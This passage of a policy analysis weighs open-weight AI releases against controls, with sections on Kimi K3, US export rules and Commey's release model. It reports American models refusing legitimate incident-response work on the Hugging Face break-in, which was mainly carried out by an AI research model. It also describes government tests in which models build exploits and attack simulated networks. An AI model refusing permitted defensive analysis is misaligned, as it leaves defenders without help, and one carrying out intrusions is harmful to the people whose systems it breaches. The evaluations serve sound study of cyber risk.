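| Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 (Meinhardt and colleagues) | 17.1%, against 15.8% for US developers | Whether anyone used the file, and for how many people |
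| New modified models on Hugging Face, September 2025 (Meinhardt and colleagues) | 63% built on Chinese models | Private versions, and whether anyone uses the public ones |
| OpenRouter tokens, late 2025 (Kotasthane and colleagues) | Nearly 30%, up from 1.2% a year earlier | Private servers and apps such as ChatGPT |

Just Security gives a more recent figure of 41% of Hugging Face downloads over a year and warns that downloads aren't the same as revenue or business use. Daily News' *Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance* reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models in total. A company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, while an automated system can download the same file every day, so even an accurate total would be a poor measure of the number of users.

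Token counts reflect actual use more closely, but they favour models that write a lot. Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. A customer who switched from a typical model to Moonshot's Kimi K3 could use about twice as many tokens to do the same work.

Tokens also differ in price. Closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 and 23% in July 2026, according to Taboga. In mid-2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. If those prices still held in July 2026 and all the other tokens came from open models, the four laboratories would still receive about 70% of spending on OpenRouter.

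### Whether free models remove the reason to invest

In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, Peter Burns argues that free Chinese models would remove American laboratories' reason to spend billions on the next model if they were just as good as the American ones. American laboratories pay for training out of the income they expect from selling tokens, and that income would disappear. State subsidies let Chinese developers survive without the same returns. Burns compares this to dumping, or selling goods abroad below cost to drive out competitors.

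If he is right, prices should have fallen sharply after R1, closed models should have lost income, and investment should have slowed. Taboga's figures cover the eighteen months that followed:

| | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a leading closed model, per million output tokens | $60 (o1-preview) | $50 (Claude Fable 5), $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Weekly OpenRouter tokens, closed models from the four US laboratories | 0.34 trillion | 13.19 trillion |
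| Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April | $44 billion | $82 billion |

Prices fell but stayed well above zero, and the newer models could do much more. Burns himself reports that the average price of a token was rising. The four laboratories lost market share, but the market was growing so fast that use of their closed models on OpenRouter still grew about 39-fold. Their income there could have fallen only if their average price had dropped by more than 97%.

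Taboga explains this by noting that customers buy a service as well as weights. A bank wants someone to keep the system running and take legal responsibility for its data, and a programmer may not want to rebuild a working set of tools. He compares open weights to free software in the 1990s, which moved profits to other parts of the industry without ending them. American firms also publish weights. Google releases its small Gemma models, and Nvidia, which gains when more people need chips, releases a family called Nemotron.

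The record is stronger evidence against a general collapse than against a weaker version of Burns's claim. Nvidia's revenue includes chips for running free models, so it could keep growing even if training the best models became a bad investment. The laboratories' income isn't profit either, and nobody knows how much more they would have earned and invested without Chinese competition. Taboga cites a study's estimate that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models. Some have switched, including the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

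Burns is also concerned about timing, because the laboratories need prices to stay high long enough to recover what they have spent. Their profit margins and training budgets would be the best test of whether prices do. The developers most at risk are those with no business besides selling a model. In July 2026 the clearest examples on the stock market were Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese firms that publish weights themselves.

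## A model of whom withholding delays

Many arguments for withholding a powerful AI model assume that attackers will get its abilities later and that defenders will use the time to prepare. Commey asks whom the policy delays. A foreign intelligence service that can't get one model may steal it, distil it or find something similar, while a small hospital's security team may have no other option. Withholding the model could then delay the hospital longer than the intelligence service.

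In the race model of Mladenovic and colleagues, players choose whether to open their models while they compete. Commey considers a later stage, when a laboratory already has a model useful for both attack and defence, and asks which release policy would be best for society.

### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people who might use the model into three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the money and skill to look for a substitute if they can't get the model itself.
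- Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and don't go looking, but more of them appear when access is easy.
- Defenders are the many separate companies, public bodies and software maintainers who would use the model to find and fix flaws.

The laboratory has four options:

- Controlled access: it hosts the model, watches how people use it and can cut them off.
- Defender-first access: it gives the model to selected defenders, then publishes the weights after a set period.
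- Safeguarded open weights: it publishes the weights immediately, with the model trained to refuse harmful requests.
- Minimally restricted open weights: it publishes them immediately with few safeguards.

In this model, safeguards on published weights are useful even though anyone can remove them. Sophisticated adversaries will remove them, but casual misusers may not bother. Commey's baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. Not every release would qualify as safeguarded. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits, so it is closer to a minimally restricted release.

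### How long each group waits

Under controlled access, each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that a group still waiting finds one at a constant rate of λ a year. The probability that it is still waiting after t years is then e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ. If a group has several independent routes, such as theft and a competitor's release, λ is the sum of their rates.

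In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. Because the waits vary randomly, defenders still find a substitute before adversaries do 42% of the time.

To compare the two groups over the long run, Commey adds up the time each one has access and discounts later years at a rate ρ of 0.35, so access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today.

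1. A group that finds a substitute at time T has access from then on, which is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ.
2. With a constant rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ).
3. The group's expected access is therefore λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).

This expression rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes at a higher rate. At the baseline values, adversaries have 2.088 discounted years of access and defenders have 1.905, out of a possible 2.857. The adversaries' advantage is 0.183 discounted years, or a little over two months.

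A policymaker may care more about a particular date. If release gives a group capability q at once, and the group would have had a substitute by time t anyway with probability 1 − e^(−λt), then release adds

q × e^(−λt)

to its expected capability at that time. With q = 1, the gains after one year are:

| Group | Rate, λ | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
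| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Near 0 | Near 0% | Nearly 1 |

Release can help defenders more than sophisticated adversaries here because more of the defenders would still have been waiting, but this depends on the date and on how useful the model is to each group (q). Commey's baseline sets q at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, so release adds more to adversaries for about the first seven months and more to defenders after that.

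### What the access figures leave out

The largest gain in the table goes to opportunists. If a unit of capability does as much harm in the hands of sophisticated adversaries as it prevents in the hands of defenders, then after a year release gains 0.50 from defence and loses 0.39 to those adversaries, a net benefit of 0.11. If opportunists can do a tenth as much harm with the same capability, the net benefit falls by another 0.10, to almost nothing. If they can do a fifth as much, release does more harm than good.

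Release is also irreversible, so Commey's baseline gives safeguarded release a one-time penalty of 0.38, slightly more than the 0.34 that a year of its everyday benefits is worth. Controlled access could also do lasting harm, for instance if someone broke into the host, but the baseline sets that harm at zero.

How much a given level of capability helps defenders also matters, and people disagree sharply about this. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories include Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the letter but thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly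 turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. Both sides have money at stake, since many signatories host open models or sell the chips that run them, and Anthropic sells closed models.

The letter's argument is more convincing for software, where the same search for flaws can lead to an attack or a repair. The best example is Hugging Face's July 2026 break-in, which the company investigated with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after American models refused the work. According to Brookings, those models' safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Commey adds that the responders had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine, and that running GLM-5.2 themselves kept the evidence away from outside providers. The intruder was mainly a closed research model that OpenAI had kept private. But this is one incident, and nobody ran the same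 investigation with and without open weights.

There is still little evidence of harm from open weights. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level and little had visibly changed after a month. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. He largely kept his view but said he was nervous about it. The disclosures don't settle the question, because each one could lead to a repair or an attack, and finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

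### When release overtakes control

Commey combines these considerations in a simple version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to capability. Let H be the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the AI model from the start. Let G be the net value of release's other effects, which is the value of more defence and everyday benefits minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses.

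Under controlled access, adversaries still do H × λ/(λ + ρ) of harm, because they eventually find substitutes. Release therefore adds only the rest, H × ρ/(λ + ρ). It is the better policy if G is larger than that, which happens when

λ > ρ(H/G − 1)

This is Commey's threshold written with fewer symbols. If G is half of H, release is better once adversaries find substitutes at a rate above 0.35 a year. If G is a quarter of H, the threshold is 1.05, so control is slightly better at the baseline rate of 0.95. There is no threshold if G is negative, because release is then worse at every rate, or if G is larger than H, because release is then better even at a rate of zero.

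So the speed of adversaries can determine the answer only in the middle of the range. Two people who agree about that speed can still disagree about release because they put different values on G.

### What the simulations show

In a fuller version of the model, harm grows more than proportionally with the gap between attackers and defenders. Commey calculated each policy's welfare at the baseline, then varied thirteen inputs together in 2,048 combinations and counted how often each policy came out best. He repeated this with narrower and wider input ranges.

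| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first access | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With the narrow ranges, controlled access is best in only 7.7% of combinations. Changing only the limits of the search could make it look like a fringe option or a leading one. Defender-first access is best at the baseline, but only by 0.045. Its best length there is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so he advises against treating that length as a recommendation.

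The simulations are more informative about which inputs matter. Controlled access is best in 25.3% of combinations when adversaries' search speed is in the slowest quarter of its range, and in 12.9% when it is in the fastest quarter. Opportunistic misuse has a much larger effect, with the share for controlled access rising from 2.5% in its lowest quarter to 38.2% in its highest. The everyday benefits of release also matter more than the speed of adversaries. A government using this model should therefore first find out how many new attackers a release would create, which, like the model's other inputs, has not been measured.

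### Giving defenders the model first

A period of exclusive access helps only if the chosen defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the period lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The baseline value of μ is 2.5, an average of just under five months. A one-year period then succeeds 70% of the time, and no period, however long, could do better than 72%. In a less favourable example, defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. A one-year period succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it forever would barely help. A laboratory that wants a head start for defenders would do better to help them install repairs faster than to lengthen the period.

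Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study the same policy as a leader-follower game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The laboratory moves first, choosing how many weeks defenders have the new model before attackers can get it. Attackers then race to find a few software flaws and build exploits for them, while defenders race to find the same flaws, write, test and ship repairs, and wait for users to install them. Landolt and colleagues solve the race backwards from its last week for each possible head start, then pick the head start that is best for the laboratory, which wants to limit both defenders' losses and the downsides of delay.

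Because the defender has more steps to complete, giving both sides a better model doesn't help the defender much. When both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and defenders' losses barely fell. When only defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had the model before it, losses fell by more than a quarter. Giving defenders exclusive access for some period was the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials, and in the main example that period lasted 24 weeks.

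The final wait for users to install a repair is a weakness. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, GLM-5.3 turned published repairs into working attacks before users had received them. Early access can still do a lot of good. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release.

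The 24 weeks should not be taken literally, however. Landolt and colleagues had no measurements of how often each step succeeds, so they asked five simulated experts, all run on the same OpenAI model, to estimate the rates from test results. They also assumed a cost of delay and that attackers can't get an equivalent model from anyone else, a possibility Commey treats as the central problem. Twenty-four weeks is about five and a half months, within the four-to-seven-month gap in hacking that AISI described as defenders' time to prepare. A rival's release could therefore end the exclusive period before the laboratory intended.

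### When the substitute comes from a rival state

Commey's paper compares one planner's options and doesn't solve a game between states. In the model, adversaries and defenders each decide how hard to look for a substitute, but neither responds to the other's effort, and no foreign government or firm decides whether to publish. A state's release might encourage a rival to publish or give it less reason to, and either effect would change the waiting times that Commey holds fixed.

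Commey does consider a rival state that already has an adequate substitute. Restricting the model then has no effect on that state's capability, but still keeps the model from defenders. Under his formulas and baseline values, welfare from controlled access drops from −1.459 to about −1.95, while welfare from safeguarded release stays at −1.112, so release's lead grows from about 0.35 to 0.84.

That calculation fits a substitute that the state has stolen or trained in secret. If the rival publishes the weights, defenders and opportunists can download them too, and the result is different. Suppose that foreign releases add 2 a year to every group's rate, as if a new one arrived every six months on average. The last column shows what happens if a use restriction then stops law-abiding defenders from using foreign weights:

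| | Baseline | Foreign weights, open to all | Foreign weights, barred to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to sophisticated adversaries by release, after a year | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Added to defenders | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Added to opportunists | Nearly 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Adversaries' access advantage under restriction, in discounted years | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.65 |

When everyone can download a foreign substitute, the laboratory's decision matters much less. Releasing its model would create few new attackers and do little for defenders, because anyone could already use the foreign model. This weakens the main arguments for both control and release.

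When a country restricts its own models, also barring defenders from the foreign model raises adversaries' advantage to more than three times its baseline size. Amodei made a related point about proposals to stop American companies from using Chinese weights. He wrote that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse a model are seldom legitimate American businesses.

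A rival's release may be only a partial substitute, a case the analysis above leaves out. In UK AISI and CAISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most capable closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try many weakly defended networks. But the American models would still be much more useful to an attacker who needs to break into a particular target, so withholding their weights would still delay that attacker.

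Each release also changes whom withholding delays. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights came out in November, matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. By then, withholding a model at the level of Mythos 5 could no longer keep its hacking ability from anyone able to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Withholding newer and stronger models could still keep their greater ability from those people.

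A group must also be able to run the model, so Commey warns against using the gap between release dates as the group's waiting time. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. A state agency may have them on the day Moonshot releases the weights, while a small hospital has to wait until a host it trusts offers the model.

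## US controls on American model weights

Between 2024 and 2026 the US government considered several times whether to stop powerful American models from spreading abroad. It restricted closed models twice, first with an export rule and then with an order to one company, and withdrew both restrictions within months. Neither restriction covered published weights. The argument for controlling closed models but not published ones depends on what a foreign rival could use instead.

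### Monitoring instead of restricting

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a study of open weights in July 2024. In *Geopolitical Considerations*, the chapter on foreign rivals, NTIA started from the fact that many American open models were then better than most closed models made elsewhere. A rival state's companies could download one, learn from its design, and spend the money they saved on products or staff. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had already used Llama's architecture and training process to build models that performed about as well. A foreign military could run the weights on its own computers without the developer knowing.

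Free weights could also make American chip controls less effective. Those controls make it harder for a rival to train a model, but a rival that can download a good one has less need to train its own.

NTIA also saw benefits in open weights. Foreign governments and companies with access to free American models have less reason to build their own or to adopt a competitor's. Widespread use of American models would help the United States influence technical standards. Allies such as South Korea and France were also supporting open models. A country that banned open weights would have to block foreign websites that hosted them, which could split the internet.

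NTIA could not say which effect was larger. It described the additional military risk from open models as unknown, and its evidence was mixed. OpenAI reported that it had cut off hackers linked to foreign governments, which it could do only because they were using its closed models. But NTIA noted that these hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones were available.

The study recommended monitoring the risks and considering restrictions if they grew. This approach lets the government restrict future models, but not those already published. It works only if warning signs appear before someone releases dangerous weights.

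### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a much stricter policy for closed models on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) mostly concerned chips, but companies would also need a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS used the amount of training computation as a proxy for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

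Companies that met security standards and were based in the United States or 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could move such weights to most countries without a licence. BIS would normally refuse applications to send the weights to anyone else. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet. The rule also covered closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

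BIS was worried that the weights of advanced models could be stolen. A terrorist group that obtained them might keep the model's abilities permanently, and a single leak could lead to copies all over the world.

The AI Diffusion Rule did not cover published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best ones less powerful than the best closed models. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks. Its examples of those benefits included small research groups studying safety and small companies making translation software. Within limits, users could train a published model further without a licence. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's legal text, the conditions for approved data centres also stated that they did not prevent "intentional publication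 of model weights, data, or code".

The best open-weight model also set a floor for the control on closed ones. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free. It therefore exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model. In effect, the threshold was

the larger of 10²⁶ and the number of operations needed to match the best open-weight model

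Suppose that matching the best open-weight model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer could then freely export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but would need a licence for one trained with 5 × 10²⁶. The open-weight model didn't have to be American, so a Chinese company's release could free American closed models from control.

This version of the floor had a weakness. Suppose a published model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations matches a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Because the open model needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold doesn't rise, and the closed model stays under control even though anyone can download its equal. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, instead exempts every closed model less powerful than the best open one, even above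 10²⁶ operations. The difference looked important a week later, when DeepSeek published its cheaply trained R1.

### How much a control can deny

The floor reflects a general limit on release restrictions. If a state can't get one model, it will use the next best one available, so a control denies it only the difference:

ability denied = ability of the controlled model − ability of the best substitute

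If the substitute is at least as good, the control denies nothing.

On the general index used earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 in December 2026 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. If a rival state's own best model scored 250 and it had no open-weight models to use, withholding Fable 5.2 would leave it 118 points behind. With Kimi K3.1 Pro available, it would be only 31 points behind, and if the next open-weight release scored 360, the gap would shrink to 8.

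The formula also assumes that the rival would have obtained the controlled model without the controls. Developers already guard their best closed weights carefully, so much of the benefit of the diffusion rule would have come from its security standards. If those standards cut the chance of theft from 10% to 4%, the rival's expected loss would be 6% of 31 points, or about 2 points.

Models with similar scores on a general index can still differ in important abilities. In the exploit tests, for example, the best closed models often gained full control of a target, while Kimi K3 never did. There was no adequate free substitute for that task, so a control on the closed models' weights could have denied a rival the ability entirely.

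The chip controls in the diffusion rule could make a control on American weights more useful, because a rival that had more trouble training its own models would have a weaker substitute for American ones. The chip controls would help less if the rival could download a good model from a third country.

### From rescission to promotion

The control on weights was never tested in practice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS also promised a replacement.

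The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, actively supported open-weight models. It described them as valuable to start-ups, researchers, and businesses with data too sensitive to send to a closed provider. It also argued that because these models could become worldwide standards, they had strategic value and the United States needed leading ones of its own. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models but proposed to help them, for example by making it easier for start-ups and universities to get computing power.

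NTIA had made the same argument about foreign adoption a year earlier, alongside its warnings. Since then, DeepSeek had shown that foreign users could get a strong free model from China. This made withholding American weights less useful, because rivals could download Chinese ones instead, and made releasing them more useful as competition. But open models give a government influence only if people choose them, and the best American one still trailed the best Chinese one in December 2026.

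### The June 2026 suspension

According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 3 June 2026 calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would test advanced AI models before release. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that the government could have access to certain models during the 30 days before their release.

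Nine days later the Commerce Department went much further, using export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

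The government cited national security but did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to other companies would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policies.

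The diffusion rule had restricted the movement of weights but not online access; the June order did restrict online access. Anthropic could shut off its models within hours, which would not have been possible with published weights.

Even so, denying a rival an advantage this way also hurt American users. A service that doesn't check its customers' citizenship can obey such an order only by shutting out everyone, including the security teams at American hospitals and banks. The order also covered only two models from one company, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Foreign customers could still turn to other closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or to open weights, so they lost only the lead that the two models had over the best alternatives.

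A longer suspension would also have worked for only a limited time. Less than five months after the order, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. A five-month delay might help defenders prepare, but this order took the models away from them too.

### The August exemption for open weights

The White House presented its voluntary testing framework to AI companies on 4 August 2026. It asked developers to submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities for testing before release but exempted American open-weight models, according to Xinhua. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

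The framework is hard to assess because the White House kept the text private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text was still unreleased. People who knew the details told reporters that companies and officials might disagree about what counted as state of the art, though models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably qualify. Testing was voluntary, but some in the industry thought releasing a model without it would be risky.

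The administration may have exempted open weights so that more American open models would compete with Chinese ones, as Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests. If testing delayed an American release by the full 30 days, the best American open-weight models' 84-day lag behind the best Chinese ones in December 2026 would grow to 114 days. Chinese developers wouldn't face that delay, and anyone who wanted to misuse a model could download a Chinese one in the meantime.

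That argument is convincing when the American model is no better than the foreign weights already available. Publishing such a model adds little to what an attacker can do, so testing it first would do little to protect anyone. The argument is weaker when the American model would become the best open-weight model in the world, because its release would give attackers capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

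The main objection to the exemption is that publication can't be undone, so testing can prevent harm only if it happens before release. Forkast, a news site, argued that the exemption leaves the government reacting after the risks are in the weights. CAISI can download and test any open-weight model, as it did with GLM-5.2, but after release its findings can only help people prepare.

Forkast also pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, which had just made the news. The framework would cover closed models like the OpenAI ones behind the break-in, but not an open-weight model with the same abilities. The incident is a good reason to test capable models before release, but it isn't evidence that open-weight models had caused similar harm.

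The exemption also gives developers a small incentive to release their weights, because they could avoid testing by doing so. Few companies would give up the income from a leading model to avoid a voluntary 30-day test. The incentive would be stronger for a company like Meta, which might release its weights anyway.

The exemption probably made little difference in August, because American open-weight models were well behind the state of the art. It would matter most if one of these models caught up, which is also when testing the model would be most justified. Officials seem to have recognised this. They told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell. Xinhua reported that a breakthrough in ability could bring these models under review.

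The floor in the diffusion rule suggests a better dividing line. The government could ask to test any American open-weight model that is more capable, especially at hacking, than the best one already published. Developers of weaker models could publish immediately. The standard would rise with each foreign release, and it would cover models that trail the best closed models but still give attackers new capabilities. Officials would need a reliable way to compare models before release, which is difficult when different tests show such different gaps between models.

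### When sharing could help the leader

These decisions are based on the assumption that a leading state usually loses when a rival gets its technology, unless it gains customers or influence in return. In *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) examine when a leader would share dual-use (civilian and military) technology with a potential enemy even without those benefits.

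In their model, a leader and a laggard have the same resources, but the leader's better technology lets it produce more with them. The leader first decides whether to offer its technology, and the laggard decides whether to accept. Then each divides its production between weapons and consumer goods.

With probability σ there is peace. Each country consumes its own goods, and the weapons are worth nothing. Otherwise there is a conflict in which all the goods go into a common pool, and each country takes a share equal to its share of the weapons. A country therefore expects to consume

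σ × its own goods + (1 − σ) × its share of the weapons × all goods

Suppose that conflict is certain (σ = 0) and the leader's technology lets it produce 100 units. Their formulas give these results for laggards at different levels:

| Laggard's technology | Laggard's weapons | Leader's weapons | Leader's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 18 | 64 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
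| 80 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A laggard with less than a third of the leader's technology makes only weapons. If its technology improves a little, it makes more weapons but still no goods, so the leader is worse off. Above one-third, the laggard also makes goods. Further improvements still lead both countries to arm more, but they also enlarge the pool of goods, and the leader's consumption rises.

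Sharing everything would bring the laggard up to 100 and leave the leader with 50. The leader should therefore share if it would otherwise get less than 50, which happens when the laggard's technology is above 12.5. Below that level, the leader won't help, so the laggard stays backward. Camacho and colleagues call this a low-technology trap.

The cutoff also depends on how likely conflict is and how much the laggard can use of what it receives. If peace is as likely as conflict, the cutoff falls from 12.5 to about 5, so the leader shares with more laggards. A laggard may be unable to use everything it receives, for example because it lacks the chips to run a large model. If the laggard can reach only half the leader's level and conflict is certain, the cutoff rises to 26. If it can reach no more than a third of the leader's level, the leader never gains by sharing.

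China is clearly above one-eighth of the American level, so the model appears to favour sharing American AI with it, but this is weak support for open weights. The leader gains from sharing only because it expects to take part of the laggard's goods in a conflict. If peace were certain, it would be indifferent. The model omits the benefits that NTIA and the Action Plan emphasised, such as foreign adoption and influence over standards. A transfer in the model also goes to one country, while published weights go to every laggard at once, including those the leader would refuse to share with.

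The results also depend on the technology being equally useful for weapons and goods. Camacho and colleagues find that if an improvement helps the laggard only to make weapons, the leader always loses. If it helps only to make consumer goods, the leader is always willing to share, though the laggard may refuse. This supports restricting models by what they can do, as the August framework did with hacking, more than by the computing used to train them.

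They also test their theory on patents filed across borders from 1995 to 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. Fewer patents went from leaders to laggards under sanctions when the technology gap was wider and the laggard was less able to absorb technology. This fits the theory, but companies, not governments, file patents. A patent also stops others from using an invention without permission, so it is a poor stand-in for a free release.

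Camacho and colleagues consider only two countries, which leaves out the possibility that a third could supply a substitute. Suppose conflict is certain and the laggard is at 10. The leader gets about 54 if it refuses to share and 50 if it shares, so it refuses. Now suppose a third country publishes technology that brings the laggard up to 90. Refusing would give the leader 47.5, while sharing would still give it 50. The leader should now share, even though it will end up worse off than before the third country published.

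## Kimi K3 and the American response

When American officials were deciding whether to control their own country's weights, they had to consider what a rival could use instead. Kimi K3 presented a different problem in July 2026, because it was a strong Chinese model that American companies wanted to use. Moonshot announced it on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Most of the argument in Washington over how to respond took place between those dates.

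### What Moonshot released

Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model so far. Much of the model consists of 896 blocks called experts, and each token passes through 16 of them. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), about 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, are active for any one token. K3 therefore needs much less computation than its size suggests, although a host still has to keep the whole model in memory.

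Moonshot also published tools for running K3 efficiently. Alibaba's cloud division and a computing platform built on Huawei chips soon had the model working on Chinese hardware.

K3 was close to the best American models at ordinary professional work. Taboga reports that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of this work and second to Claude Fable 5 on another. It was slow, at about 33 tokens a second, and Moonshot didn't price it as a cheap substitute.

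K3 was much weaker at hacking. It scored 32.2% on a test of building working exploits from known flaws, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). UK AISI and CAISI published that result on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. K3 could therefore replace an American model for programming with little loss, but not for developing new exploits.

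### What the White House alleged

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot in a post on X of breaking American rules to build K3 (Stan, 2026, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*). He wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of distilling Fable in violation of Anthropic's terms of service.

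Feng wrote a few days later that Moonshot had not disclosed which chips it trained K3 on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House about the remedy and argued that the United States should embrace Chinese models instead of banning them. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run those models. In November, China's embassy in Washington responded to a later American proposal by saying that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

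Nvidia needed a licence to supply the chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. But BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If Moonshot only rented GB300s from a Thai data centre, it may have broken no export rule in force at the time.

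The distillation claim is harder to assess. Anthropic had switched Fable off for much of June because of the Commerce Department's order, and Francis (2026), in an essay for *Palladium*, writes that Moonshot released K3 only a week after Fable returned. Moonshot would have had to do most of K3's training before Fable's return, so Fable's answers could have improved K3 late in training but could hardly have been the basis of the whole model. Earlier American models might have contributed more.

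K3's poor hacking results don't show how much distillation contributed to the model. Fable is a reduced version of Mythos, so a model that learned from Fable would pick up little skill at hacking, but a model whose developer had never concentrated on hacking would also do poorly. Measuring the contribution would require comparing K3 with a version trained without answers from American models, which only Moonshot could build.

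### Four possible responses

The American options came down to four moves. They affect different people, and Moonshot or China can answer each of them.

| Move | Moonshot | American users | Users elsewhere | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
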